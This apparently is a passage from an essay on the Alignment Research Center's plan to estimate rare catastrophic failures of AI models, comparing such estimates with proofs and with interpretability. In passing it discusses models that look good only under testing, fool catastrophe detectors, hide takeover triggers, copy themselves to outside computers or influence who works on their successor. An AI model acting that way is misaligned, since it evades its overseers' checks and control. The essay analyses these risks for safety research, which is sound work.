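He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems that exceed people at nearly everything make its researchers unnecessary. Those goals are to explain trained models automatically and efficiently, to extend this to models trained on real-world data, and to produce estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling cannot. The three estimates are roughly consistent. If "very likely" means 90 percent and "less than 50-50" means 40 percent, there is a 36 percent chance that both bets succeed. A 10 percent chance overall would then mean that, if both bets are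 right, ARC has a somewhat better than one-in-four chance of finishing in time.

Christiano thinks this is worth trying because he sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI reaches that level. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent of its current value, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. He also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, that is, between February and August 2027.

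These are the judgments of one person, who has spent years on the idea and now runs the organization. The evidence for the second bet is much weaker than for the first. The largest trained network ARC has explained has 32 weights. Researchers working by hand have explained larger networks well enough to prove things about them, including the max-of-*k* transformers with about 8,300 weights, but those networks are still at least 100 million times smaller than a model with a trillion weights. In the August discussion, an ARC researcher wrote that ARC can't yet succeed on even the simplest networks and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

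Little has changed since then. ARC's blog lists no research post newer than its June 2026 overview. One commenter on the August announcement claimed to have calculated the accuracy of the 432-weight AlgZoo network from its weights, but he has kept his code private and posted a summary that a language model wrote. The accuracy in the summary, 0.953019, is identical to the sampled figure. An independent estimate would normally differ a little, because sampling has random error. An exact match is what one would expect from sorting the errors in a sample into categories and adding them up, which explains errors already observed rather than predicting them. Until someone else can run the method on new networks, his claim is not evidence that the challenge has been met.

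In October, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued that people can interpret far more of a network's neurons than researchers had thought (Hindustan Times, *AI models may not be so opaque after all*). That result concerns what individual neurons mean, so it does not provide the estimate of a whole network's behavior that ARC is looking for.

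## Whether a machine-checked verdict can stand in for understanding

If ARC's plan works, an algorithm will give developers estimates such as "one catastrophic answer in a billion inputs," computed from an explanation that no person has read. Mathematicians have faced a similar situation since the 1970s, when computers began checking more cases than people could, and they still disagree about what such results are worth.

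### What the number rests on

Anyone who acts on the estimate has to trust five things:

- The statement of the property has to match what people want to prevent. If the detector overlooks some kind of catastrophe, the number will be too low.
- The input distribution has to resemble what the model will receive after release.
- The estimator has to draw sensible conclusions from the advice. ARC has no agreed set of rules for this, so nobody can yet check an estimator against them.
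- The search for structure has to be thorough, because one missed connection can make a common event look rare.
- The training record has to be genuine, because the advice comes from it and the estimator does not check the advice.

The estimate includes none of these doubts, and when it is very low, they can add more to the overall chance of failure than the estimate itself. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that one of the five is wrong, and that in this case the model fails once in a thousand inputs. The overall chance of failure is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the estimate of one in a billion. Lowering the estimate to one in a trillion would hardly change the overall chance.

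### The four-color theorem

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-color theorem, that four colors are enough to color any map without giving neighboring countries the same color. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and a computer spent more than 1,000 hours checking them.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting Appel and Haken's computer-assisted argument as a proof changed the meaning of the word. Mathematicians can check every step of a traditional proof themselves, but here they had to trust a machine for part of the argument. Tymoczko considered that trust empirical, like trust in an experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians whose greatest member, Simon, has proved so much that his colleagues begin to accept "Simon says" as a step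 in a proof. Tymoczko's point was that even if Simon is always right, his word is not a mathematical argument. The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that going through a proof is how people check it, not part of what makes it a proof. On his view, Appel and Haken had only used a new way of checking.

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston wrote that the dispute arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with whether it was true. He believed that a mathematician's job is to advance human understanding, and that proofs are one way to do this. Early in his career he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and other mathematicians then left the field. He came to think that he had proved the results in his papers without passing on the way of thinking behind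 them.

Later work removed most of the doubt about correctness. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof in Coq, a program that checks every logical step, including the computer's part of the argument. But this did not address Thurston's concern. Even a simplified proof from 1997 left 633 arrangements for a computer to check, and a long list of cases gives little idea of why four colors are always enough.

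### Proofs written by an AI system

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. OpenAI acknowledged that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

If a result has no Lean proof, a mathematician has to read the argument or rely on the model's track record, which is close to accepting the result on authority. If it has one, the model's reliability does not matter, because a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules and would reject a false proof whoever wrote it. Other programmers can write their own kernels and check the same proof again.

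Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. The four-color theorem is false if countries can have detached territories that must share the mainland's color, so a correct statement must require each country to be in one piece. The kernel cannot detect a definition that omits this condition. If the model also wrote the formal statement, a person has to read it, but it is usually much shorter than the proof.

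Unlike a checked proof of the right statement, a heuristic argument can be overturned, and the structure it misses can take a long time to find. In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed treating each large number *n* as prime with probability 1/ln *n*, independently of the others. This implies that fairly short stretches of numbers contain close to the expected count of primes. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that, however far along the number line one goes, some of these stretches contain noticeably more primes than expected and others noticeably fewer, because divisibility by small primes creates a pattern that Cramér's model ignores. Mathematicians had known about divisibility for more than two thousand years, but it took 49 years for someone to show that it makes this prediction fail.

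A Lean proof requires much less trust than a heuristic estimate. Both need a correct statement of the property, which for a theorem can include the input distribution. But a proof needs no training record, and a mathematician who missed some structure would fail to find a proof rather than find a false one.

The Alignment Research Center has described a special case of its matching sampling principle that would narrow the gap a little. It requires a single estimator that works for every computer program that stops within a million steps. If someone built one, people could inspect it as thoroughly as they inspect Lean's kernel, and use it for every kind of network. Its verdicts would still depend on the advice and on whether the search for structure had missed anything.

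### Trusting a method for its record

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can reasonably believe the result of a computer simulation that nobody can follow, as long as the process behind it usually gives correct results. They call this view computational reliabilism. Evidence that a process is reliable can come from testing the software, checking that small changes to the method don't change the result, looking at past successes and failures, and consulting experts. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* gives the precedent of steam engines, which people used long before they understood the underlying mechanics.

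Researchers could collect all four kinds of evidence for an estimator. They have already compared cumulant propagation with sampling on random networks, and they could test a new estimator as Wu and Hilton did, on the rare outputs of small language models. But such a test would take too much computation for a one-in-a-trillion event in a large model, so the estimator's track record would have to come from smaller models and more common events.

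A good record also justifies only limited confidence. If an estimator passes 300 independent tests without a serious error, its failure rate on similar cases could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In the calculation above, a 1 percent failure rate put the chance of catastrophe at 10,000 times the estimate.

The case against relying on a record starts from epistemic opacity, a term the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined in 2009. A process is opaque to a person who does not know every element of it that bears on whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible to know them all. ARC's explanations would probably be essentially opaque, since reading one with a trillion numbers would take about 32,000 years at one number per second.

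Opacity matters most when someone has to decide whether a new case resembles the old ones. A person who knows why a method works can tell when those reasons no longer hold. Its record of success covers only certain kinds of cases, so anyone relying on the record alone has to guess. This is also why Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in their philosophical account of mechanistic interpretability, contrast a model's predictions with an oracle's. People can believe an oracle only for outside reasons, such as its past accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want people to believe a model's claim because of the content of the explanation behind it.

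ARC's plan combines the two. The estimator would reason from the content of the explanation, but readers would trust its estimate largely because of its record and any theorems about its average accuracy. Trusting an estimator for its record means assuming that it will keep behaving as it has, which ARC refuses to assume about a model. ARC could reply that a model may have learned to look good during tests, while a fixed algorithm has no such history. That seems fair for the estimator, but it is weaker for the advice, which will come from training runs that nobody has tested.

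### What understanding adds

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that people can anticipate a network's behavior in new situations only if they know how it works as a whole. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability tests could not have predicted this. Researchers who examined CLIP's insides found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. A similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner would be dangerous.

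Putting labels on fruit would have exposed the problem immediately. The hard part was thinking of that test, and the idea came from looking inside the model. An estimator doesn't help people think of tests, because it only estimates the quantities they choose.

ARC replies that the estimator can answer a very wide range of questions. If the advice describes a network's structure, the estimator ought to do at least as well as sampling on all sorts of questions about the network, as long as nobody chose the questions to defeat it. Someone could ask how often CLIP's answer changes when a random word appears in the picture, or how often any small addition changes it. The second question is broad enough to reveal the weakness even if nobody has thought of labels. But a person would still have to describe a distribution of small additions that includes written words.

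The condition that the questions are not chosen adversarially is also hard to meet in ARC's own training proposal. That proposal is to search for the input distribution on which the model's catastrophe rate is highest, while training the model to lower that rate. If the search uses the estimator's numbers, it will tend to pick distributions on which the estimator overestimates the rate. ARC's accuracy condition is an average over random contexts, so it does not cover questions that a search has selected.

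Understanding also helps people repair faults. Kästner and Crook expect it to allow "surgical interventions," in which an engineer changes the part of a network responsible for a problem. The Hyperdimensional essay expresses hope that engineers could turn down the parts that produce cheating or deception, or watch a model's internal activity for signs of them while it runs. ARC would instead use gradient descent to lower the estimate, so no one would need to know what went wrong. This could work just as well if the estimator is accurate. If it isn't, someone who sees only a lower estimate can't tell whether the model improved or the estimator began to miss the problem, whereas an engineer who knows the cause of a fault can check whether a repair removed it.

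The European Union's AI Act requires some of this understanding. As Kästner and Crook point out, Article 14 requires people who oversee a high-risk system to properly understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, and be able to intervene. An overseer could not learn from a failure rate alone what the failures look like or what to do about them.

Noticing that the property itself is badly chosen seems to be the benefit of understanding that is hardest to replace. Suppose a company asks how likely its model is to copy itself to an outside computer, and the estimator correctly returns one in a trillion. The model might meanwhile be influencing which employees work on its successor. The estimate would not cover that, so the company could still be in danger. Someone who could read the model's reasoning might notice this and realize that the company had asked the wrong question.

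ARC's partial answer is to use a broad property, so that its catastrophe detector would not need a list of every kind of catastrophe in advance. But a more capable model might fool the detector, and work on mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's remedy for that, is mostly on hold.

### The hope that people can read networks after all

All of this would matter less if people could learn to understand large networks directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle of explanatory optimism holds that they can. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behavior of an intelligent system of a certain kind. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. The principle allows people plenty of time, good explanations, and tools that extend their memory.

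Alien concepts would threaten this view. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term for concepts that a model relies on and that nobody can translate into human terms. A concept that people lack today is not alien if they could learn it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi model their principle on the idea that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, and suggest that some minds may likewise be able to understand any mind of comparable power. They don't argue that the principle is true, and they leave others to work out the "explanatory complexity class" in its definition. They say that strong evidence against the weak form should make interpretability researchers consider changing direction.

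ARC's approach requires less than interpretability does, because an estimator might still work on a network full of alien concepts that people could not interpret. Even if explanatory optimism is true, understanding could come too late if people took longer to understand a model than the model stayed in use.

Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, is the strongest recent case for optimism. Researchers had long thought that networks store unrelated concepts in the same neuron to save space, an idea called superposition. Their standard example was a neuron in an image network that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who had helped develop this view, now thinks the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. It also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

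Cammarata's alternative explanation, which he calls recursive generalization, is that a neuron starts with one concept and extends to related ones. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy." Another neuron responded mainly to "pr" but also to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. He decoded the strings and found "pr" words in them.

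The Hindustan Times reports that in 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7 percent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With current AI tools and a random sample of 500 neurons, he now estimates that about 70 percent have one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative responses, or "poles," separately. He estimates that about 90 percent of the poles have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. He says models with up to trillions of weights look similar.

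The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns that the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent is not a like-for-like comparison. The figures come from different models, and the new audit counts a neuron with one main function and several offshoots as a success. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability." Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and that several of his examples still mix concepts. A loose definition matters because someone who has seen everything a neuron responds to can often invent a description that covers it all. A stricter test would be to write the description first, then use it to predict the neuron's response to new inputs. Cammarata calls the essay a working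 hypothesis, and a technical paper is still to come.

Nanda's other objection, which would hold even if the figures were right, is that people may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. He gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world whenever a neuron for socks is also active. A network with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs, and a plan could depend on many more than two neurons. The unexplained 2 to 4 percent is also a problem, because in a network of that size it amounts to 20,000 to 40,000 neurons, far more than a hidden trigger would need.

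Cammarata's reply to part of this is that understanding accumulates. Each neuron people identify limits what its neighbors can be doing, as in a crossword, so he thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than searching it for one thing, such as deception. He expects deception to consist of smaller pieces that nobody would know about without looking. Understanding the whole network would also help with badly chosen properties, because researchers would see the pieces before deciding what to measure.

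Nanda's objection is also a reason to want an estimator. No person can check 500 billion pairs of neurons, but an algorithm that carries covariances through a network includes every pair in a layer. Readable neurons could make it easier to write advice for the estimator, because people or AI systems could suggest which concepts belong together. But estimates and readable neurons can't replace each other. ARC's researchers could describe five neurons in their 432-weight network and still had no estimate of its accuracy, and they could not have learned from an accurate estimate what the neurons were doing.

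### Which decisions a verdict can settle

How much understanding people need depends on the decision. Kästner and Crook accept that low-stakes systems need less explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that one can interpret a neural network only at some chosen scale of precision. They point out that guaranteeing a critical system's safety may take far more precision than monitoring or steering it.

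An estimate would be enough for comparing versions of a model. If the estimated probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million after a week of training, developers should stop and investigate, even if both figures are ten times too high. They can see that something has changed without understanding the network, and then look for the reason.

A high estimate is also a stronger reason to delay a release than a low one is to go ahead, because a mistaken delay loses the company time but can be corrected, while a mistaken release may do permanent harm. Frequent false alarms would waste a lot of time, but developers would see the loss quickly and could measure it.

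A low estimated failure rate should not be enough to justify an irreversible decision, such as giving a very capable model control of critical systems, until the method has a track record on rare failures in networks trained to hide them. Researchers could build that record by planting failures that occur at a known, very low rate and giving the estimator no hint of what to look for. Even then, people would need to understand the property, the input distribution and the estimator's rules well enough to argue about them. All three can be short enough for a person to read, as the statement of the four-color theorem and Lean's kernel are. People still could not inspect the search for structure, which by ARC's own test has so far fully succeeded only for the ten-weight network.
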